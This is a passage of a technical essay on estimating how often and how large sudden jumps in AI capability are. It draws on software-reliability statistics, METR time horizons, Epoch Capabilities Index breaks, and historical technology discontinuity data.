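Butler and Finelli wrote for builders of flight controls, whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight may need to be as low as one in a billion. That means about 10 billion hours between failures on average. One copy of the system would run for an average of over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce their first failure.

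Butler and Finelli then checked whether a growth model could shorten the wait. In one experiment, removing six bugs from a program had cut its failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the target. By this estimate, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. For five other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line holds down to the target, which nobody could check. Butler and Finelli point out that a model that is accurate for moderately reliable software may be wrong for extremely reliable software.

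AI forecasters need to distinguish 0.1 jumps a year from 0.6, which is easier than distinguishing one failure in a billion hours from two. But they can't run 10,000 copies of the history of AI research to measure the rate. They also have the same trouble with extrapolation as reliability engineers, because a jump model that predicts small, frequent improvements well could still be wrong about a large, rare one.

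Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good track record could replace testing. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the engineer starts with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose safety buffer has held for five models in a row can put the chance that it holds for the sixth at 6/7, or 86 percent. Even this figure assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are. A new model may differ from the last in ways that make a new technique possible.

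*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back and argues that the original basic message is still valid, but objects to readers who took it to set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the assumptions, such as whether the test equipment could be trusted, had become more important.

Their 1993 paper describes a simple way to include such doubts: treat the assumptions as one more uncertain event, and assume the worst if they are false. If a forecast gives probability p when its assumptions hold, and they hold with probability s, then

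P(jump) ≤ s p + (1 − s)

Low forecasts depend much more on their assumptions than high ones do. If the developer calculates a 1 percent chance of a jump in six months and is 95 percent sure of the assumptions, the bound is 6 percent, and five sixths of it comes from the 5 percent doubt. For the 28 percent forecast, even 10 percent doubt raises the bound to only 36 percent.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

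Much of the difficulty is in choosing the prior, because an expert can rarely give a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few of these probabilities. It then uses whichever prior consistent with them leads to the worst conclusion.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who states just one belief, such as 99 percent confidence that a safety system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. Engineers had informally argued that such strong confidence justifies treating a weaker figure, such as one failure in 1,000, as certain. But in the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the probability that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be just over 1 percent, ten times the engineers'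 figure. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until the system has worked without failure for a long time.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that contain a few failures. They considered a company that wants 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars cause fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, who cause about one every 92 million miles. A standard non-Bayesian calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires 69 million if the company is already 90 percent confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if it is only 10 percent confident. Prior confidence therefore changes the requirement almost sevenfold, and the method can be more or less strict than the standard one.

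Being conservative requires even more extra evidence in an example from Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 successes in a row to reach a 99 percent probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. With the conservative method, it takes between about 39,000 and 47,000, even though all the beliefs the method uses agree with the uniform prior.

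Salako and Muhammad also show that the method's guaranteed minimum probability of future success can be zero, no matter how many successes there have been. This happens when the software has failed at least once and the expert has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges.

The same thing happens with breakthroughs. Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent sure that the arrival rate is below 0.2 a year and has no other opinion about it. The worst-case prior puts this 70 percent on a rate of exactly zero. Three past breakthroughs rule out zero, so all the probability moves to the other 30 percent, which the prior can put on any higher rate, however large. The worst-case chance of a breakthrough next year is therefore 100 percent.

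If the forecaster can also rule out rates below 0.05 a year, the worst case falls to 35 percent. The worst prior now divides its probability between rates of 0.05 and about 0.62 a year. The most favorable prior that fits the same beliefs gives 5 percent, so the forecaster can report a range of 5 to 35 percent without choosing a complete prior, and can show which belief the range depends on.

A bound of this kind is conservative only for the question it was calculated for. Salako and Muhammad stress that a different question has a different worst prior, so a developer would have to repeat the calculation for next year, the next decade and each danger threshold. The bound also assumes that the statistical model is correct. In earlier work on software, Salako and a colleague found that even slight dependence between successive failures could change the results significantly. *The Unnecessity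 of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) therefore applies the conservative approach to the choice of model as well as to the prior.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends this approach by deriving bounds for an assessor who is unsure which types of failure occurred. The extension suits breakthroughs particularly well because AI forecasters are often unsure whether a rise in scores came from a new technique or from more of the old one. A similar method could let them state a bound without first settling how many new techniques arrived, though the range would be even wider.

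### Lowering the requirement

When the evidence can't support a claim, engineers sometimes change the system so that it needs a weaker one. Bishop and colleagues describe a case at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. The plant also had a simpler shutdown system built from hardware. A review found that the plant could rely more on this backup, so the software needed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it.

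According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines went further and advised against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looks. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and never assume fewer than, say, 0.1 jumps a year. The zero-event bound would not go below that figure even after 30 years without a jump.

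## What AI capability series show about curve shapes and breaks

A forecaster needs a record of past breaks to estimate an arrival rate for AI. Two series are long enough to search for breaks. METR's time horizons begin with the 2019 language model GPT-2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers models from late 2021 onward. Researchers have fitted more than a dozen curves to these data. They disagree about the shape of the trend, but most find that it became steeper in 2024.

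### Why METR kept a plain exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon for 12 leading models. With only two parameters, the line explained at least 96 percent of the variation. They considered three more flexible curves and decided against each:

- A double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows, would probably overfit 12 data points.
- A logistic looks just like an exponential at first, so the data couldn't reveal when a plateau would come, if ever.
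- A random-growth model that can reach infinity, like one that David Roodman fitted to economic data, often has very large uncertainty.

The random-growth model is the closest of these to a jump model. Kwa and colleagues accept that large uncertainty may be appropriate in a long-term forecast, but they considered quantifying future changes in the trend beyond the scope of their paper and discuss them only in words. They expect that training models to act as agents and using AI to automate AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power would slow it down.

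They do calculate how much a change would matter. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of o1, an early reasoning model, and a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon is about 4.8 years away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. Over several years, a change of slope therefore matters much more than a change of level, as in the jump model.

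There was already some sign of a change in the long-run trend, because the reasoning model o3, from April 2025, was further above it than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But only seven of the leading models dated from 2024 or 2025, so Kwa and colleagues left testing for a change of slope to later work.

The newest points matter most for spotting a break but are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks but re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction. None of the 230 or so tasks is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the estimate. Using only the private tasks lowers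 this estimate to just over 7 hours, and fitting other reasonable curves to the success rate lowers recent horizons by up to 35 percent. The difference between 12 and 7 hours is about three quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress if horizons double every four months.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online post from 2026, reanalyzes METR's data with Bayesian methods. It estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It then compares four shapes for how ability grows over time. Linear growth, which corresponds to METR's exponential, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months for the recent models in the main analysis.

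The table shows when each curve reaches horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from AI Futures, a group that forecasts when AI could automate coding.

| Growth of ability | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
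| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The four curves fit the existing data about equally well. The post's leave-one-out scores, the same kind that stacking uses, differ in total by at most about 6 points of log probability. Converting those points directly into weights could still give one curve 400 times the weight of another. But leave-one-out scores test interpolation, so they can't show which curve will hold in 2030.

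A forecaster who averages the four curves therefore has to choose the weights, and the post concludes that "your priors rule here". If each curve's predicted date has a roughly lognormal distribution, the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is about 87 percent with the quadratic, 74 percent with the power law, and under 1 percent with either of the others. Equal weights give about 40 percent.

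The post also fits a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR staff member replied to the post that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period well. The post's writer refitted all four curves to the longer record. Their scores still differed by only about 3 points, which didn't help to choose between them. But adding the older AI models produced a visible bend that a single smooth curve struggled to follow, which is evidence of a break. The writer thought that two straight lines meeting around the release of o1 would look better but didn't fit them, partly because the calculations took too long.

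The other dispute was about reliability. The post argued that METR's horizons for 80 percent success are about ten times too long because METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR staff answered that their curve already reflects those differences, since they fit it to every task of a given length. The writer conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method but still doubted that it captured the full effect. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, not shorter. The statistician also noted that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human completion time, and the rest had estimates. Even the post's tenfold correction moves the forecast dates by only 10 to 20 months, because it lowers the trend without changing its slope.

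### The plateau forecast and what happened next

Ge and colleagues used METR's data to argue that a plateau was also plausible. Behind their simple S-curve, which passed its midpoint in June 2025, was a model with two components:

h(d) = γ₁ b(d) × (1 + γ₂ r(d))

Here h(d) is the time horizon of a model released on date d, b is the capability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply the components because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

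In their preferred version, b and r are both S-curves. The base curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026. On this account, gains from reasoning took over just as gains from base models began to slow, which made the total look exponential. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

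They tried other shapes for the two components, including splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials. The table gives the errors on the data they used for fitting.

| Curve | Mean squared error in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning exponentials | 2,875 |

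These errors are weak evidence about which shape is right. The last curve becomes METR's exponential if the reasoning term is set to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. It did far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part curves to success and failure on individual tasks, then measured their errors in the horizon, whereas they fitted the single S-curve directly to the horizons. Squared errors in the horizon also depend almost entirely on the latest models, because early models' horizons were so short (GPT-2's was 2 seconds).

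Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and didn't claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible, but wrote that it would depend on another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The version for a 2026 machine learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has the same aim but turns the original title's question into a statement. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

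The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Epoch AI's compilation of METR data puts the time horizon at 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so an S-curve with its midpoint in June has a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Astral Codex Ten treats the next model released after the analysis as proof that the plateau call was premature. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than three times that ceiling, and the estimate from private tasks alone was more than twice the ceiling. METR's switch to a new set of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap, since METR found that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

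METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from o3's 91 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives less than five hours by March 2026. The two-part S-curve gave nearly the same forecast for that date but predicted a plateau later. It is unclear whether Opus 4.6's result required the further breakthrough that Ge and colleagues had described, or only more progress in reasoning.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

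Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves more strictly, by testing how well each predicts scores it was not fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main measure was the typical error over the following six months.

They compared eight curves: a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that speed up by different amounts. They applied these to four measures of capability:

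- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code with five attempts and no outside tools.

On the first three measures, the separate lines did best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The main findings held across four ways of preparing the data, such as including only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large companies.

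On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. Developers also may not have trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, whereas mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If the speed-up depended on checkable answers, a forecaster would need different jump sizes for different kinds of task.

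The separate lines work better as a description than as a forecast, because Epoch AI drew the division after it was clear that reasoning models mattered. The first ECI test used data only up to June 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, so nobody could have fitted a second line then. None of the eight curves includes a probability that some later kind of model will need a third line. The researchers also scored single predictions rather than probability distributions, so their results can't show whether a wider interval would have been well calibrated.

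The label "reasoning" is also imprecise because it covers several related changes. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models spend more computation on each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. The data don't separate the effects of these changes.

The faster slope may not last either. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A model of permanent changes in slope would leave out this possibility, so the forecaster would need another parameter for how long the faster growth lasts.

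### When the break happened

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for a break without specifying which models were reasoning models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which presents the method behind the ECI, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that each model has one capability level and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. They then fitted two joined lines to the best models' capability levels over time and estimated the date of the bend from the data.

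Epoch AI later did the same with a longer version of the index. The table compares the estimates.

| Analysis | Date of the break | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 38 benchmarks | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| Epoch AI, ECI | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| Epoch AI, METR time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI, separate lines on three measures | None (split by type of model) | 2 to 3 times, plus a one-off jump |

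In the ECI analysis, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it. The result is based on 17 record-setting models. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion to calculate odds of 5.7 to one for the bent line over a straight one. Averaging the two with equal prior weights would therefore give the straight line about 15 percent of the weight. When the researchers resampled the data, 90 percent of their estimates put the later rate at between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. They didn't compare the bent line with a smooth acceleration.

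Oddly, the estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the break, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release.

The bend may appear too early because both analyses required the two lines to meet. If a new technique causes a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, joined lines can fit the jump only by bending too early. With Epoch AI's slopes, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the bend back to April. The best score rose from 132.3 to 136.4 on the day of the release, but the old trend would have added about 2.5 of those points since the previous record in May. The remaining 1.6 points would account for about half of the five-month gap. The published margins of error for individual models are larger than 1.6 points, so the data can't show whether a jump explains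 the early bend. Some other improvement in early 2024 may have started the acceleration.

### Missing a break, and false alarms

Ho and colleagues extended the old line from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst starting date, just as reasoning models were arriving, and every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. A change of slope takes time to produce a large error, so the small error here doesn't show that a straight line would also forecast well after a large jump in level.

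Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly someone could detect a change of slope. They generated benchmark scores from artificial histories in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, then looked for a bend. With a realistic amount of noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when the acceleration applied to every model than when it applied to only a quarter of them. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

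Two or three months would be early enough to help a developer who tests every six months. However, the method also produced many false alarms. In artificial histories with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof of acceleration.

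Suppose a forecaster starts with the 28 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough that came from three events in ten years. If the method catches every real acceleration and gives a false alarm in 38 percent of cases without one, an alarm raises the probability to only about 51 percent. The probability would be 74 percent with the best false-alarm rate and 42 percent with the worst.

The method raised no alarm on the real data because Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at a doubling of the slope, and the slope after the 2024 break was 1.95 times the slope before it. A slightly lower threshold would have detected the break but also produced more false alarms.

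### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

Dated forecasts provide a more direct test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores for AI agents at the start of 2026. They extended a straight line for the best models' Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers. They then used an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. On older data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the leading models, a lower error than four of the five alternatives they tried.

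They made separate forecasts for different amounts of elicitation, which can change scores a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks with their simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one. That is a gain of 1.2 in log odds, slightly more than the new technique adds in the invented example. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast a much smaller gap, 55 versus 66 percent, probably because fewer people had worked on elicitation there.

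The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54 percent with little elicitation and 87 percent with the best available. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, December 2025) listed scores of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0 for GPT-5.2 and 76.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 87 percent forecast was about 6 points too high. The 54 percent forecast assumed a simple scaffold that the companies weren't using, so these scores don't test it.

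Pimpale and colleagues had expected that any error would make their forecasts too low. They fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the reasoning period and warned that o1 and its successors might exceed even the high forecast. Reasoning models did become the norm, but the best score still fell short. One reason may be that they set the ceiling at 100 percent. Ho and colleagues note that mistakes in some benchmarks limit the highest possible score, and a lower ceiling would slow progress near the top whatever the method. The forecast of when a model would reach 90 percent was less precise. Its central date was March 2026 and its 95 percent interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so a top score of 81 percent in December was compatible with it.

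Scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, can change suddenly. Pimpale and colleagues expected the average score to be 0.73 in January 2026 and to reach 1, which they call the expert baseline, around December. Their 95 percent interval for the date of reaching 1 was almost eight years wide. METR later compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on public RE-Bench tasks, counting a run as a success if it matched the average human result after about eight hours. On the four tasks where Opus 4.5 sometimes failed, the average success rate was 25 percent for Opus 4.5 and 97 percent for Opus 4.6.

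This isn't the same standard as a score of 1, and choosing tasks on which the older model had failed exaggerates the gain. But the result suggests that progress on RE-Bench was faster than the central forecast. These few tasks also explain almost all of the difference between a 12-hour and a 7-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 in METR's main series. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the result mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate, together with the model's strength on optimization problems. In a series this noisy, a forecaster could easily mistake such a gain for the effect of a new technique.

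### The index in 2026

The ECI allows a longer test of the steeper trend. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 154 points. Growth of 15.5 points a year from there would put the top score at about 164 by late July 2026 and 169 by early November.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Epoch AI's July scores were 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 159 for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. These scores were close to the trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 later beat the earlier trend with a record 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The new record is about 5 points above the line extended from Gemini 3 Pro. The slope from before the 2024 break would have given only 162.

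The result may be the start of a second break. Even at 18 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval for the slope, the line would have reached only 171 or 172. But Gemini 3 Pro's score could have been anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4, and a line starting at 158.4 would reach about 173 at the ordinary slope. One record-setting model also isn't enough to tell whether the level has jumped, the slope has increased, or growth has been accelerating smoothly. The false-alarm rates that Ho and colleagues found are a good reason to wait for more models before deciding.

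### Counting the breaks

The time horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index all speed up around the arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster should count this as one clear method discontinuity rather than three, because the series include many of the same AI models and the scale built by Ho and colleagues explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Counting reinforcement learning, longer computation and written reasoning as separate techniques would give two or three discontinuities, but the data don't show when each one occurred or how large it was.

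The count also leaves out techniques that METR's procedure could hardly detect. Kwa and colleagues used the same basic scaffold for most models and spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving it for only two. This makes the models easier to compare, but a better public scaffold can appear without changing the series. The gain from 33 to 62 percent on SWE-bench Verified was that kind of improvement. A developer who needs a safety buffer against new elicitation would therefore underestimate how often new techniques arrive by counting only the bends in METR's trend.

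With one break since early 2019, the gamma formula and the Jeffreys prior give about a 17 percent chance of another in the next year, or 26 percent if a second break turns out to have happened in late 2026. The size of another break is even harder to estimate, because estimates for the first range from a 1.4-fold to a threefold increase in speed.

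## What historical collections say about the frequency and size of jumps

The history of AI contains one clear break and perhaps a second, but bridges, explosives and computer memory have much longer records. If AI progresses the way other technologies do, a forecaster could use jumps in those technologies to estimate how often jumps in AI will occur and how large they will be. Some researchers have counted individual jumps, while others have measured the errors of simple forecasts without identifying which errors came from jumps.

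### Jumps measured in years of progress

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances to learn how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends (37 by another of the group's counts), including ship size, chess ratings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each advance by how long it would have taken at the old pace:

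size in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values.

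*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calls a discontinuity large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if one of the researchers judged that it clearly broke an established trend. Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities, and the paper describes each one.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
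|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
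| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Five more events, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused moderate robust discontinuities. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to be sure. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three robust events.

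Neither of the two AI trends contained a substantial discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the type of curve used for the earlier trend. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola that heads toward infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

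Several of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster every year after 1903, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly across the ocean. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. The 1957 missile likewise broke the record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic, and Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast the jump. AI developers might be able to do something similar by tracking the separate skills a dangerous task requires, though this wouldn't help with a technique nobody has thought of.

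Jumps in level also tended to come with changes of slope. From a quick look at the data, Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The method makes some overlap likely, because the researchers usually recognized a new, faster trend only after two discontinuities in a row, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A single lasting change of slope could therefore count as two jumps.

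### Why the count is not a rate

AI Impacts started with about 90 suggestions from readers, social media, a cash bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. It then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. The group wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen. It calls the frequency of jumps it found a "loose upper bound" for similar trends.

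Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had 0.001 of these discontinuities a year, or 0.002 among trends that had at least one. Pooling the years from all the trends lowers the rate to about 0.0002 a year, because a few trends include thousands of early years with hardly any data. Of the new data points, 1.4 percent were large robust discontinuities.

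These figures are an upper bound only for jumps of at least 100 years of progress, a very demanding standard in a fast-moving field. METR's time horizon doubled about every 207 days, so even a ten-year discontinuity would multiply it by about 200,000. The new technique in the invented example adds 1.0 in log odds. That is five years of progress at the jump model's drift of 0.2 a year, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. Jumps large enough to exceed a safety buffer could therefore be common in AI without contradicting AI Impacts' low rates.

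The counts also allow a rough check of the Poisson assumption. If the 88 discontinuities of all kinds had arrived at the same average rate in every trend, only about four of the 38 trends would have had no discontinuities, but 18 had none. Jumps cluster in certain trends, partly because some have longer records. The 14 large robust discontinuities, some of which came from the same event, fit a common rate much better. At that rate, about 26 trends would have none, and AI Impacts found 26. But with 14 cases, this check could detect only large differences between trends.

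### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for discontinuities. Sempere judged each technology mostly from its Wikipedia article and concluded that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities were "big", which is 24 percent of the sample. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8 percent.

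The estimated yearly rate of big discontinuities depends on the starting date. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for one was 1,055 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. Sempere then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, or about 1 percent a year.

The 1 percent rate applies only to technologies that ever show a big discontinuity, and a forecaster can't know in advance which ones will. If the other 38 technologies had each gone 100 years without one, including those years would lower the rate to about 0.2 percent. For AI, Sempere raised the chance that a large robust discontinuity ever happens to 30 percent. He also raised the rate, if one does happen, to 2 percent a year, but described these changes as a judgment rather than a calculation.

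An AI Impacts researcher objected that some of the 50 items were broad, such as robotics, and others narrow, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of them. The base rate for a single technology should be much lower. Sempere divided the list into broad and narrow items and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each group, which is some evidence against the objection, though both groups were small. The researcher also thought that AI might be one of the broad fields. If it is, a jump somewhere in AI might or might not affect a dangerous ability.

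The table shows how far the rate moves with the definition.

| What is counted | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| Large robust jumps, all years pooled (AI Impacts) | 0.02% |
| Large robust jumps, average trend (AI Impacts) | 0.1% |
| Large robust jumps, trends with at least one (AI Impacts) | 0.2% |
| Big jumps, technologies that ever show one (Sempere) | 1% |
| Large robust jumps per data point, at four points a year (AI Impacts) | 5.5% |
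| Breaks in AI capability, one since early 2019 | 17% |

Four points a year is roughly the rate at which new models set records on the ECI. The first and fifth rows use the same historical jumps, but the fifth is more than 250 times as high because it counts new results instead of calendar years. If jumps come from attempts to improve a technology, counting results makes more sense, since AI developers produce far more results in a year than pyramid builders did.

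### Records in games and AI benchmarks

Shorter and more numerous series avoid the problem of comparing AI with pyramids. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records, and 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. For the benchmarks, their model of the size of each improvement is

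log(z_(t+1) − z_t) = α + β log t + ε

Here z_t is the log odds of success at the t-th record, and ε is normally distributed noise. Each benchmark has its own α, but all the α values come from one normal distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records also uses data from the others. Pesaran and colleagues linked their interest-rate regimes in the same way. The estimated β is −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

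To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model's average error was 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for predicting no change. For speedruns, they used the first ten records in each category to predict the later ones, and the average error fell from 0.77 to 0.59 percent.

These tests measure how well the model predicts the size of a new record once someone sets one. Every test case was therefore an improvement, which makes a forecast of no change easy to beat. In a harder test, Erdil and Sevilla also simulated when records would fall. The model's typical error eight weeks ahead was 3.2 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for the no-change forecast, but this test covered only speedruns.

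The noise term in the benchmark model has a standard deviation of about 1, so the 95 percent interval for the size of an improvement spans a factor of more than 50. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most about one improvement in fifty is ten times the size of recent ones.

By the same estimates, the first improvement on a typical benchmark has about a 9 percent chance of being at least as large as the invented technique's gain of 1.0 in log odds. The chance falls to 1.7 percent for the fifth improvement and 0.7 percent for the tenth. In a year with three improvements, the fifth to the seventh, the chance of at least one gain that large is about 4 percent, compared with 14 percent under the parameters that the developer assumed for the jump model.

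This 4 percent may be too low because the model can only be fitted to benchmarks with at least four record results. If a new technique nearly solves a benchmark in one step, researchers may move on before that benchmark has four records. The benchmarks included would then show too few large jumps.

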